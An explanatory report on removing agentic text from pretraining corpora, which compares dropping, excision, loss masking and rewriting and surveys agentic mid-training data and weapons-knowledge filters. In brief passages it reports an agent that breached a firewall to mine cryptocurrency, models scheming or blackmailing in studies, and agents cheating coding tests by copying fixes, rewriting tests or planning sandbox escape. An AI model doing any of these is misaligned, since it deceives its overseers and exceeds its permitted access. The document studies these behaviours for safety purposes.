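# Removing agentic content from pretraining data: whole documents or passages

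## What counts as agentic content, and five ways to remove it

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous collection of text, called the corpus, adjusting the model to predict that text better. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this involves billions or trillions of examples, processed on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. Pretraining produces a base model, and further training, called post-training, turns it into a system that follows instructions and carries out tasks.

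Before pretraining, developers clean the corpus by removing duplicates, some private or copyrighted material and some dangerous knowledge. They could also remove agentic content, which is text that shows someone or something choosing and carrying out actions toward a goal, such as an AI agent's log of commands or a step-by-step account of fixing a fault. They could discard every document that contains such text, or deal only with the relevant passages.

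A document here is one unit of a corpus as stored: a web page, a code file, a full agent transcript. A passage is any stretch shorter than that, from a few tokens to several paragraphs (the technical literature often says "span"). A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a model reads and predicts. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, pretraining lowers the quantity

loss = − Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

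where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token to which it gave one in a hundred adds 4.6. Training shifts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the sum falls. Each token enters the formula in two roles, once as the thing to predict and then again as context for the tokens after it. Some of the removal methods below take away both roles and one takes away only the first.

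### Why anyone would want it out

Agentic content is a concern because people write about what they want and what they did to get it, and a model that predicts human writing learns to continue such accounts. *Goals Without Authors*, a post by LawZero, a research organisation that works on non-agentic AI, uses "implicit agency" to mean goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. It argues that this behaviour originates in pretraining and that reinforcement learning, the later training by reward, strengthens it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that the goals need not appear in the prompt, because a model may infer that a certain type of person would have a certain goal and then generate words that enact it.

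The same paper, however, treats agency as depending on affordances (the ability to act in the world), goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree, and it holds that a model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed. Goal-directedness typically comes from instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, or from a user who writes a goal into the prompt and connects the output to real actions. If that is right, filtering would remove worked examples of competent goal pursuit, which later training and prompting draw on, rather than a drive toward goals, which pretraining would not have created. That would still be a benefit, but a smaller one than LawZero's picture of seeds suggests.

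The evidence does not settle the matter. LawZero cites an agent at Alibaba that opened a connection through the company's firewall and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency, as well as laboratory studies in which models schemed or blackmailed. But it concedes that such studies have mostly recorded signs of implicit agency without tracing them to the training data or any other particular source. LawZero also favours a differently trained system over filtering. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, in which expressions of goals stay in the data as evidence to explain.

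Rathi and Radford (2026) argue more directly for removal in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They name several candidates, including stories about misaligned AI that might be self-fulfilling, and writing about how developers test and monitor models, which could help a model scheme. These candidates only partly overlap with agentic content. A manual on monitoring isn't agentic, because it shows nobody pursuing a goal. An account of a server repair is agentic but contains no misaligned AI.

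### Drawing the line

The working definition has four parts: an actor, a goal, a choice of action and the carrying out of that action. It describes text, whereas most published definitions of agency describe systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, calls agency observable behaviour that consistently steers outcomes toward a target despite obstacles, as a chess program works toward checkmate whatever the opponent plays. Nobody can check a single passage for consistency across situations, because it records at most one episode of steering.

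A tool-call log is the clearest case of agentic content. It records a model's requests to outside programs, such as running a command or opening a file, and the results. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents such a trajectory as a set of standing instructions followed by repeated triples of user request, assistant action and observation. Nearly every token is part of carrying out the task, so a developer who wants to remove agentic content will want to remove the whole log.

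In a support thread, one person describes a fault, a second suggests a remedy, and the first tries it and reports back. The thread contains the whole sequence, though no single author wrote all of it. Such threads also contain greetings, thanks, arguments about brands and facts about the product, so they are almost inherently mixed documents.

A recipe has a goal and ordered steps but doesn't show anyone cooking, so under the working definition it stays in the pretraining data, while a blog post about how someone rescued a split sauce is removed. This boundary is the hardest to defend, because instructions can be turned into demonstrations. Xu and colleagues had a strong language model convert procedural web text into 10,000 tool-use trajectories. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on them raised its accuracy on a test of multi-turn tool use from 28% to 45%. Ordinary how-to text therefore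 contained material for teaching agentic behaviour, but the experiment did not test whether a model learns that behaviour from the raw text alone.

A passage in a novel where the villain forges a letter to ruin a rival also counts as agentic, because the villain has a goal, chooses and acts. So does much of the rest of fiction, history and biography. Which passages to remove first depends on the purpose of the filter. Someone worried about what a model can do would start with repairs and tool logs and might keep the villain's passage, while someone worried about what a model will tend to do would remove that passage first. LawZero's example of a bad influence, the sentence "My goal is to destroy the world", doesn't meet the working definition because it states a goal but shows no action.

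Xu and colleagues needed a rule that a machine could apply, and they used a narrower one. Under their labelling prompt, a text qualified if it contained multi-step operations involving an app, a website, a computer or another machine. That rule excludes the villain and nearly all recipes, but includes instructions that nobody is shown following. In a random sample of about 250,000 text segments from Ultra-FineWeb, a large web corpus, roughly 14% qualified, which gives a rough idea of how common such material is. But this figure counts segments that contain a workflow, not the tokens the workflow takes up, so it doesn't show how much more text would be lost by removing whole documents than by removing only the relevant passages.

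### One post, five operations

An invented example is a 1,000-token forum post by a volunteer who runs a rowing club's website. The first 450 tokens describe the club, its photo archive and the yearly hosting bill. The next 200 describe a repair. The site had stopped responding, so the volunteer logged in and suspected the web server program, but found it running. The volunteer then checked the disk, found it full of old log files, deleted them, restarted the server and loaded the home page to make sure it worked. In the last 350 tokens, which begin "It has run fine since, but the disk is still small", the volunteer asks whether to rent a bigger machine. Only the 200 tokens about the repair are agentic, and the other 800 are harmless.

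Dropping removes the whole post, so the model neither gets it as input nor learns to predict it. This loses all 800 harmless tokens along with the 200 agentic ones.

Excision with the ends joined deletes the 200 tokens and closes the gap. The model trains on the remaining 800 tokens as if they were the whole post. This keeps every harmless token, but "It has run fine since" now follows a sentence about the hosting bill, so "since" refers to nothing and "it" seems to mean the bill. The model learns to predict the words after the cut from a context that nobody wrote.

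Excision with a placeholder marks the gap. Rathi and Radford replace each unwanted token with a special token that stands for hidden text, which would put 200 identical markers in the middle of the post. A developer could also use a single marker for the whole gap. The model still learns to predict 800 tokens, but its input now shows that text is missing and, with 200 markers, how much. The developer has to turn off the training signal on the markers, as Rathi and Radford do, or the model will learn to write them.

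Loss masking keeps all 1,000 tokens in the model's context, but the developer multiplies the loss on the 200 agentic tokens by zero, so the model isn't trained to predict them. When the model predicts "It has run fine since", it can still use the full repair as context. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) deliberately uses this arrangement. The model's internal representation of a masked token still changes during training, but only in ways that help predict the unmasked tokens after it.

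They tested it on toxic Reddit comments mixed into the last four billion tokens of a one-billion-parameter model's pretraining. Compared with a model trained on the same comments in the ordinary way, the masked model produced less toxic text, and its internal states made toxic and non-toxic comments easier to tell apart. This result is ideal for content moderation but awkward for keeping agentic behaviour out, because a model that has learned to follow a repair in order to predict its aftermath may also have learned much of how to carry one out.

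Rewriting replaces the flagged passage with new text. A language model might reduce the 200 tokens to a 40-token statement that old log files had filled the disk and taken the site down for an evening. The training model then learns to predict all 840 tokens of the revised post. This keeps the fact, leaves "since" with something to refer to, and removes the sequence of guess, check and correction. However, the 40 new tokens are a machine's wording and may be wrong. Rewriting the entire post exposes the other 800 tokens to the same risk.

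| Operation | What the model sees | Tokens it learns to predict | Harmless tokens lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping | nothing | 0 | 800 |
| Excision, ends joined | 800 original tokens | 800 | 0 |
| Excision, placeholder | 800 original tokens and one or more markers | 800 | 0 |
| Loss masking | all 1,000 tokens | 800 | 0 |
| Rewriting the passage | 800 original tokens and 40 new ones | 840 | 0 |

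The zeros in the last column apply only if the developer knows exactly where the repair begins and ends. In practice, the developer has to find the repair with a classifier, a smaller model that scores text.

### Precision, recall and the trouble with a document rule

Two numbers describe how well the finding went. Precision is the share of the removed text that was rightly removed. Recall is the share of the target text that the developer caught. (With masking and rewriting, "removed" means masked or rewritten.)

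Suppose a classifier flags 220 tokens of the rowing post, including 180 of the 200 that belong to the repair. Precision is 180/220, or 82%, and recall is 180/200, or 90%. Removing the flagged tokens deletes 40 harmless ones and leaves 20 agentic ones. A lower threshold, which flags tokens on weaker evidence, might flag 300 tokens, including all 200 agentic ones. Recall would rise to 100%, but precision would fall to 67%, and the post would lose 100 harmless tokens. Researchers often choose the threshold that maximises the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.86 for the first setting and 0.80 for the second. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, so a developer who worries more about leaving 20 agentic tokens than about losing 100 harmless ones would choose the second setting despite its lower score.

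Dropping the post gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%. A better classifier cannot raise that precision, because the whole document is either dropped or kept. If a share s of a document is agentic, dropping it removes (1 − s)/s harmless tokens for every agentic token. That ratio is 4 for the rowing post, where s = 20%, and 49 for a page with a single agentic sentence, where s = 2%. For an agent transcript that is 95% agentic, the ratio is about 0.05, so there is little reason to work at a finer grain.

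The choice gets harder across a corpus. For example, a corpus might contain 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each: five agent logs that are agentic throughout, twenty posts like the one above, each one-fifth agentic, and seventy-five documents with nothing agentic in them. The corpus then has 9,000 agentic tokens and 91,000 harmless ones. A strict rule that drops every document at least one-fifth agentic removes all 9,000 agentic tokens but also 16,000 harmless ones, for a precision of 36%. A lenient rule that drops only documents more than half agentic removes no harmless text but misses 4,000 agentic tokens, for a recall of 56%. Any threshold between one-fifth and one-half gives the same result as the lenient rule, because no document's agentic share falls in that range. A perfect passage-level method would remove all 9,000 agentic tokens and no harmless ones.

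Real document filters involve the same trade-off. In a 2025 post on pretraining data filtering, Anthropic describes scoring each document for harmfulness, removing those above a threshold, and adjusting the threshold to trade safety against usefulness. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining, reports that the F1-maximising threshold would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus. Its document filter used a stricter cutoff, removing the highest-scoring documents, which together made up a fifth of all tokens.

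Leniency is risky if short leftover passages can teach a model much, and Rathi and Radford give a reason to think they can. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, trained on English documents with only occasional snatches of French in them, yet its makers could still get basic French out of it. French is easy to pick out of English text, so this case may exaggerate how much scattered repair stories would teach.

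How much this matters depends on how agentic tokens are spread over real documents. A document rule works well if most of them are in dedicated transcripts, but badly if most are in forum posts. Under the strictest rule, the 14% that Xu and colleagues found would mean removing about one web segment in seven, but nobody can compute how much of that text is harmless without a count of tokens.

### Four questions, and a missing experiment

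A developer choosing among the five operations needs answers to four questions, and the rowing post raises all of them.

- How much harmless text does each one lose? Dropping costs 800 tokens; the others cost whatever the classifier flags by mistake.
- Does cutting damage the remaining text, or leave a gap that a model can detect? The stranded "since" is damage. A row of markers is an open announcement that something was there.
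- Do the surroundings of a removed passage still teach the behaviour? "It has run fine since, but the disk is still small" tells an attentive reader that somebody repaired something, and roughly what.
- What does each one cost to compute? Dropping needs one score per document, cutting and masking need a score for every token, and rewriting needs a language model to write new text.

The direct way to answer them would be to remove agentic content from a pretraining corpus, once by document and once by passage, then train a model on each version and compare. No one appears to have published that experiment, though a few recent papers come close. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compared base models pretrained with and without agentic data and found that later reinforcement learning was more stable and reached a higher level on the model pretrained with it. That supports the idea that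 pretraining prepares a model for later agency. But the developers added purpose-made tool-use transcripts rather than removing the forum posts and stories from ordinary text.

*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) follows one model through successive stages of pretraining. The third stage introduces both transcript-like data and training on much longer texts, so any change in ability could come from either. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), the experimenters cut passages from agent transcripts, but they removed only harmful actions and used the edited transcripts to fine-tune a finished model.

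Most of the evidence therefore comes from other kinds of text, and medicine is the most common stand-in. Rathi and Radford chose it because their models were too small to show dangerous capabilities. They found that filtering tokens preserved more of the models' harmless abilities than filtering documents did. *DETER* also uses medicine. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) targeted a body of knowledge too, dropping whole documents about biological weapons. It states that its main test measures factual knowledge and leaves out agentic tool use.

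Agency is a way of behaving that turns up in every subject, so it lacks the distinctive vocabulary that medicine has. Rathi and Radford's classifier identifies tokens related to medical knowledge, which they acknowledge is a proxy for tokens that improve medical ability. They only hypothesise that their results extend to filtering for misalignment. They also contrast medicine with toxicity: filtering out medicine removes most medical tokens from training, whereas the words in toxic writing also appear throughout the rest of the data. Agentic content looks more like toxicity in this respect. "Checked", "full", "deleted" and "restarted" are ordinary words, and the repair is agentic because each step depends on the result of the one before. A classifier that had learned to recognise text about servers would flag the volunteer's harmless question about renting a bigger machine and miss the villain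 and the forged letter.

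## Agent transcripts and pull requests in current training corpora

Developers add most of the agentic content they knowingly give a model during mid-training, a late stage of pretraining in which a nearly finished base model trains on a smaller, selected mix of data. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) describe such a stage at NVIDIA in unusual detail in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. They note that ordinary pretraining corpora contain almost no records of agents at work, and give two practical reasons. Pretraining usually feeds a model 4,000 to 8,000 tokens at a time, too few for a long agent transcript. It also usually trains the model to predict every token, including the many in a transcript that the agent didn't write.

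### Transcripts made for training

NVIDIA's mix contains over a million agent trajectories, totaling 39.4 billion tokens and 30 million tool calls. Each trajectory records a model working inside a scaffold (or harness), a program that passes the model's requests to a computer and returns the results. The agent's turns alternate with tool responses, such as a file listing or the output of a failed test. The collection covers more than ten scaffolds because training on one transfers poorly to others. In an early snapshot of 859,176 trajectories, 17% had a single agent turn and about a third had more than twenty.

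*No Second Run* (2026), a report from SII and Xinxu AI on training a 30-billion-parameter model, describes how to make such records in bulk. The process starts with 260,000 pull requests, which are proposals to change a shared code project. AI agents turned 220,000 of them into exercises, each with a working copy of the project, an instruction, and tests that the old code fails and the accepted change passes. Small and medium-sized open models then attempted the exercises in nine scaffolds and produced about two million trajectories. The 1.1 million that remained after checks contain more than 100 billion tokens, about 91,000 each, and other sources brought the total to 134 billion.

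The model was trained on only part of that data. Agentic data made up 15% of the 200-billion-token last stage, or about 30 billion tokens, which is about 0.25% of the 11.8 trillion tokens in the whole run. The earlier stages had no separate category for agentic data.

Some of the checks were for cheating. An agent could pass an exercise by copying the accepted fix from the project's history, installing an already repaired version of the software or rewriting the tests. The developers also looked for agents whose written reasoning included plans to escape the sandbox, the closed environment they ran in. NVIDIA screened for leaked solutions too, and its filters removed about 1% of the snapshot, mostly unfinished runs. Developers therefore already drop whole transcripts because of what an agent did in them, but the transcripts they keep can still teach a model unwanted habits.

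Agentic data also covers tasks outside software. *Youtu-LLM* (2025), Tencent's report on a two-billion-parameter model, lists 200 billion tokens of trajectories, of which 70 billion concern code, 60 billion web research and 25 billion tool use and planning. Another 20 billion show an agent solving mathematics problems, and the remaining 25 billion are reasoning texts that a language model rearranged into analysis, plan, action, reflection and summary. The last two kinds do not clearly fit the working definition of agentic content. Someone who solves an equation has a goal and chooses steps toward it, but acts on nothing outside the page. A developer who wants to keep mathematical skill would probably leave them in.

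### Pull requests as agentic text

A pull request may mix a description of a fault (an "issue"), the affected files, comments from other developers, and a series of commits, which are saved changes with the old and new lines. NVIDIA collected 12.1 million pull requests, which total 200 billion to 2 trillion tokens, or roughly 16,500 to 165,000 per pull request, depending on how much of the surrounding project each document includes. The change itself is the same length in both versions, so this formatting decision can alter the agentic share of the document tenfold.

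The record also leaves out much of the work. It shows which lines changed, but not how the developer found the right file or what they read first. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) fills in a plausible version of that work:

1. The builders download merged pull requests with their linked issues and all their commits, and discard those that bots created. For the Python part of the corpus they keep only changes to between one and five Python files, which leaves about six million of thirteen million.
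2. They work backwards from the commits. If a commit changed a file, the developer must have needed that file, so the builders fetch it as it stood before the first commit and list it under "Relevant Files Found".
3. A language model writes a short summary of the change and replaces uninformative commit messages, such as "fix", with descriptive ones.
4. The builders arrange the parts in the order in which an agent would meet them: project, issue, files, summary, edits. In the Python part, each edit appears as a search-and-replace command of the kind that coding agents issue.

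One of the resulting documents concerns Waitress, a Python web server that wrongly stripped certain characters from web request headers. The document contains the issue, the relevant file and the model's summary, and ends with an edit that deletes one line. It reads as though an agent had found the file, thought about it and fixed it, but this is a reconstruction, and the real developer may have opened other files first.

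One corpus contains 68.6 billion tokens of documents made from about ten million pull requests. Because these documents contain no live test results, the corpus also includes 74,000 trajectories (3.1 billion tokens) from running a real agent on executable tasks. Three-quarters of those runs ended with failing tests, and they were kept because they show realistic debugging.

The same backward method works on quite different records. The Youtu-LLM team started from academic papers and legal decisions, treated each citation as something a researcher had to find, and generated the searches that would lead to it, producing over 20 billion tokens. *MidTool* (Jiang, Wang et al., 2026) starts from web pages, PDF manuals and code, and argues that the knowledge behind tool use is scattered through such documents and seldom appears as a clean demonstration. Of its 20.3 billion tokens, 10.8 billion are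 the documents themselves, 7.7 billion are questions and trajectories that a model derived from them, and 1.8 billion are trajectories from other sources, such as real tool definitions. If a developer removed every trajectory from a corpus, the records used to generate trajectories would still remain.

### What the data does to a model

The usual test is SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must repair 500 real faults in software projects and automatic tests check the repairs. The Youtu-LLM team post-trained their model with and without the agentic mid-training stage. The stage raised the share of faults repaired from 12.4% to 17.7%, and the score on GAIA, a test of web research, from 31.1% to 33.9%. The score on BFCL V3, a test of calling tools correctly, fell from 59.3% to 58.0%. The comparison model appears to have skipped the stage instead of training on other text, so some of the gain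 may come from extra training of any kind.

The team also measured the model during the stage with questions about what an agent should do next. The score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens across a total of 340 billion, and much of the rise came in the first 34 billion. If the same curve held for a filtered corpus, each halving of the agentic text would lower the score by the same number of points, and a filter that removed 90% of it could leave much of the effect in place. This extrapolation is rough because the curve follows one model through a single run, and nobody trained separate models on different amounts of agentic text.

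NVIDIA's report contains the closest thing to an experiment in dropping whole transcripts. Singhal and colleagues mid-trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model for 100 billion tokens each, one on the full mix and one on the mix without agent trajectories. They then fine-tuned both, and a third copy without mid-training, on the same agent demonstrations. The copy without mid-training repaired 59.7% of the faults, the one mid-trained without trajectories 60.5%, and the one mid-trained with them 63.5%. Each figure comes from one training run, and the team warns that differences of a point or two may be noise. But when they repeated the test in six scaffolds, the averages were 48.1%, 49.9% and 59.8%, in the same order, so a test in one scaffold can evidently understate the effect of the trajectories.

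*daVinci-Dev* suggests that pull requests can contribute more than this result implies, so removing transcripts may be a smaller part of the job. It fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model on a small set of agent transcripts, about 0.11 billion tokens. The model repaired 38.0% of the faults without mid-training, and 46.4% when it was first mid-trained on the rebuilt pull requests, with no real transcripts. After fine-tuning on a larger set of 0.7 billion tokens, the scores were closer, at 56.6% without mid-training and 58.2% with it.

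The two teams' results may be compatible. NVIDIA's shortest fine-tuning run used 33 billion tokens, about 300 times the small set in *daVinci-Dev*, and that much fine-tuning could hide the effect of training on pull requests. NVIDIA also left its pull requests in their natural layout, whereas *daVinci-Dev* arranges its documents to imitate the order in which an agent works. Nobody has varied the layout and the amount of fine-tuning separately. Until someone does, a developer who removes transcripts but keeps pull requests should assume that a little later training could turn the model into a capable agent.

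In *daVinci-Dev*, models could work as agents without fine-tuning only if their mid-training included real transcripts; the rebuilt documents alone were not enough. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 47.1% after mid-training on transcripts alone and 54.8% after mid-training on transcripts and the Python pull requests.

Running an agent through hundreds of repairs is slow, and base models often fail such tests for uninteresting reasons such as a badly formed command. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on an open model with 320 billion parameters, therefore also measures how well the model predicts trajectories that it has not trained on. The measure is bits per byte,

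BPB = − (1/B) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens to be scored and B is the number of bytes they take up. This is the pretraining loss from the previous section in different units. Dividing by bytes makes it possible to compare models that cut text into tokens differently. A lower value means that the model gave a higher probability to what a competent agent did.

Singhal and colleagues use a narrower version that scores only the turns that most affected the outcome and excludes the formatting of tool calls, which would otherwise dominate the result. Their model improved from 0.171 bits per byte before mid-training to 0.144 after 100 billion tokens and 0.140 after 500 billion. But the measure did not track results after fine-tuning closely enough for the team to use it to choose recipes. A poor score for a filtered model would show that it predicts agents badly,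 but would be weak evidence of how quickly further training could fix that.

### Which turns carry the behaviour

NVIDIA tested whether a model should learn to predict both parts of a trajectory, the agent's own turns and the tool responses. One copy of the 30-billion-parameter model trained with loss masking on the tool responses, so it learned to predict only the agent's turns. The other copy trained on everything. After the same fine-tuning, the masked copy repaired 37.8% of the faults and the unmasked copy 27.5%. With three attempts per fault, the figures were 53.0% and 41.6%. These scores are much lower than the ones above because both copies used an earlier fine-tuning recipe. The team ran each version once, but a ten-point gap is far larger than the noise they describe. They tentatively suggest that tool responses are long and messy, and that learning to predict file dumps and error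 logs takes capacity away from learning what to do.

The experiment supports the view that the agent's turns are enough as prediction targets for a model to learn the behaviour, provided the model can see the tool responses around them. It does not show that those turns are necessary, because both copies had every token as context and neither trained on the tool responses alone. *daVinci-Dev* applied no mask during mid-training, so it trained on every token, and still reported gains, but it ran no masked version for comparison.

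A developer who wanted to keep agentic behaviour out would reverse NVIDIA's mask, hiding the agent's turns from the loss and training on the tool responses. That would remove the training targets that taught the most. However, a tool response depends on the command before it, and a model can hardly predict a test's output without working out what the last edit did to the code. Training would therefore still reward the model for following the agent's actions closely, as with the masked comments in Wang and colleagues' experiment. How easily such a model could then learn to act is an open question. The tools for trying the reversed mask exist, since the *IQuest-Q1* team already sets its masks token by token instead of by speaker.

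### Labelled collections and mixed documents

Agentic content is distributed very differently across the sources in NVIDIA's training mix. The sizes and shares below come from NVIDIA's report. The last column is an inference from the report's descriptions, because it gives no agentic token counts for any of these sources.

| Source | Unique tokens | Share of the mix | Where the agentic content probably is |
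|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trajectories | 39.4 billion | 10.0% | throughout each document |
| Issues and pull requests | 216.9 billion | 40.8% | in commits and discussion, among much plain code |
| Edits and commit histories | 16.0 billion | 3.0% | in the sequence of changes |
| Code repositories | 104.1 billion | 20.0% | little, since this is finished code |
| Build and test logs | 6.5 billion | 1.2% | little, since machines wrote most of it |
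| Repeated pretraining data | about 2 trillion | 20.0% | scattered through threads, stories and articles |
| Other long documents | 67.4 billion | 5.0% | unknown |

The trajectories are easy to drop because they are stored as a labelled collection. A developer can set their share of the mix to zero without needing a classifier or a threshold. This also removes some harmless text, but that text is mostly file contents and program output, and the repositories probably contain similar code anyway. Transcripts that people post on websites or save in their own code projects are harder to remove because they would enter through an ordinary web crawl, without the label. NVIDIA's remark that pretraining corpora hold almost no agent interactions suggests that such transcripts are still rare, but they will presumably become more common as more people use agents.

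Pull requests, edits and commit histories together contain 233 billion tokens, about six times as many as the trajectories. They are also labeled, so a developer could remove them just as easily, but would lose nearly 44% of the mix, including a great deal of explanation of why code is the way it is. If many of the quoted files also appear in the repository data, the loss of unique text would be smaller than the token count, but nobody has measured that overlap.

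Cutting passages should be easier here than in a forum thread, because a pull request is already divided into fields. A developer could keep the issue and the finished files and cut the commits and review comments without classifying any text. NVIDIA already does something similar by masking parts of its edits and commit histories. The model trains on 10.0 billion of the 16.8 billion tokens (a slightly different count from the one in the table) and uses the rest only as context. But a model can still learn a good deal from a description of a fault and the code that fixed it about the steps between them, and no one has tested how much agentic skill would remain after the cut.

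Agentic passages in forum threads, memoirs and novels are harder to remove. They are mixed into the ordinary pretraining data without labels, whether they describe someone repairing a club's website or a villain forging a letter. To remove only these passages, a developer needs a classifier.

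## Dropping whole documents: weapons knowledge and writing about AI

A developer can also use a classifier to score each document as a whole and drop those that score too high. The best-documented attempts to keep dangerous text out of pretraining work this way. Two removed documents about weapons, and a third removed documents about AI, which are closer to agentic content.

### Biological weapons

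*Deep Ignorance*, a paper from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, aimed to produce a model that knew little about biological weapons and was hard to teach about them. It used published research on subjects such as dual-use virology as a stand-in for dangerous facts. This research is close to what a weapon-maker would need but fairly harmless in itself. Its data filter has two stages.

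1. **Word list.** A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on these subjects. The team discarded terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. Any document with two or more of them went on to the second stage. That was 8.42% of the 410 million pretraining documents and 9.36% of the mid-training documents.
2. **Classifier.** A small model, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, read each flagged document in chunks. If a single chunk scored above the threshold, the whole document was out. The team set the threshold very low, at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the mid-training data this stage removed 4.96% of all documents, a little over half of those that the word list had flagged.

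The "strong" version of the filter skips the classifier and drops every document the word list flags. The "weak" version does the same in pretraining, but in mid-training it drops only the flagged documents that the classifier also rejects. To replace what was removed, the team added more documents that the word list flagged but the classifier approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. Every model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

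The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about the same kind of biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the team removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options together, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

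| Filter | Multiple choice | Options hidden | General tests (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list throughout (strong) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, then classifier in mid-training only (weak) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version they stayed nine or ten points above chance, probably partly because they could rule out implausible options. Filtering did not clearly harm scores on the general tests. The weak filter's apparent gain comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it may be noise.

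The last row matters most for the choice between removing documents and removing passages. Adding the classifier throughout returned many harmless documents to the corpus, yet the model learned hardly any more of the unwanted biology. Much of what the word list alone removed therefore didn't need to be removed.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of papers that the filter targeted. The models withstood this more than ten times as well as models with only post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts how a model internally processes dangerous material.

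The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of what the models had trained on, and an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run many thousands. The team argues that good data would be the bottleneck, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That argument is weak for agentic content, because agents produce millions of transcripts. In the *daVinci-Dev* experiments, a small set of transcripts was enough to turn a base model into a working agent. That model's pretraining data had not been filtered, so a filtered model might need more transcripts, but an attacker could easily find them.

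Filtering also failed when someone supplied the missing facts in the prompt. The team generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. With the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, even when the answer was in the prompt, but no model withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still treats supplying the missing facts as a main limit of filtering, although it ranks filtering among the most durable defences for models that anyone can download.

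Agents normally receive a prompt, which usually contains standing instructions and a list of tools, and often worked examples. The biology result shows only that the prompt is an obvious way around a filter. A model without agentic pretraining might still make poor use of such a prompt, because picking up a way of working from one example is harder than copying a fact out of an abstract.

### Anthropic's filter and the 33% figure

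*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's work on the wider target of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper compares six ways of scoring a document. The method that needed the least compute measured how densely a document mentioned names from a list of dangerous items. Another flagged a document if a model trained on weapons text predicted it much better than an ordinary model did. This method might suit agentic content, which has no vocabulary of its own, because a model trained on agent transcripts could replace the word list.

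The team had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they had a language model write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written definition of harm, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run over a whole corpus. The team instead scanned the data with a much smaller model that they had fine-tuned on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

They also tried a two-step filter that combined the small model with Claude. The model pretrained on the filtered data knew slightly more about weapons than the one pretrained on unfiltered data, even though the combined filter should have been an improvement. The team explains this by saying that real web pages differ from the invented documents in the test. Anyone building a classifier for agentic content will also be tempted to test it on invented examples. This result suggests that a high score on such a test is weak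 evidence that the filter works until someone has trained a model on the filtered data.

For each threshold they tried, the team pretrained one model on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples. At the threshold they chose, 0.939, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The fall is 2.9 percentage points, or about 9% of the original score. The team instead reports a 33% relative reduction, because a model that knew nothing would still get a quarter of the four-option questions right. They compare only the parts of the scores above 25%:

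(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

The filtered model lost about 33% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. This is a reasonable way to measure knowledge, but when both scores are near chance, small errors in them can change the result a lot. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so if the two were off by that much in opposite directions, the loss could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%.

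The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* lowered accuracy on the full set of WMDP-Bio questions from 52.8% to 39.9%, a 46% reduction by the same formula. The two figures are only loosely comparable, since the models, subjects and thresholds all differ. Anthropic's team picked a threshold at which they could detect no significant loss on tests of prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge and natural science. Natural science was the most at risk, because chemistry and biology are closest to the removed material.

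### Writing about AI

Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could also filter out papers that describe how an AI might scheme or sabotage. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested more broadly whether a model trained on many accounts of AI behaving badly comes to behave that way when told it is an AI.

Their word list removed any document that contained certain terms, such as the names of AI companies, technical terms like "RLHF", and fictional machines like HAL 9000. It also removed documents that contained both a word for an intelligent machine and a negative word, for example "robot" and "kills". The list had to catch all 230 documents in a labelled sample that showed AI, or some other non-human intelligence, in conflict with people, while flagging less than a tenth of the corpus. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining documents and 7.88% of the mid-training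 documents. The team replaced the flagged documents with repeats of documents that had passed.

They also used language models to generate about 11 billion tokens of news reports, research papers, stories and lectures. In each one, an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes either the aligned action, which its developers would want, or the misaligned one. When the team used these documents, they made up about 1% of the training data.

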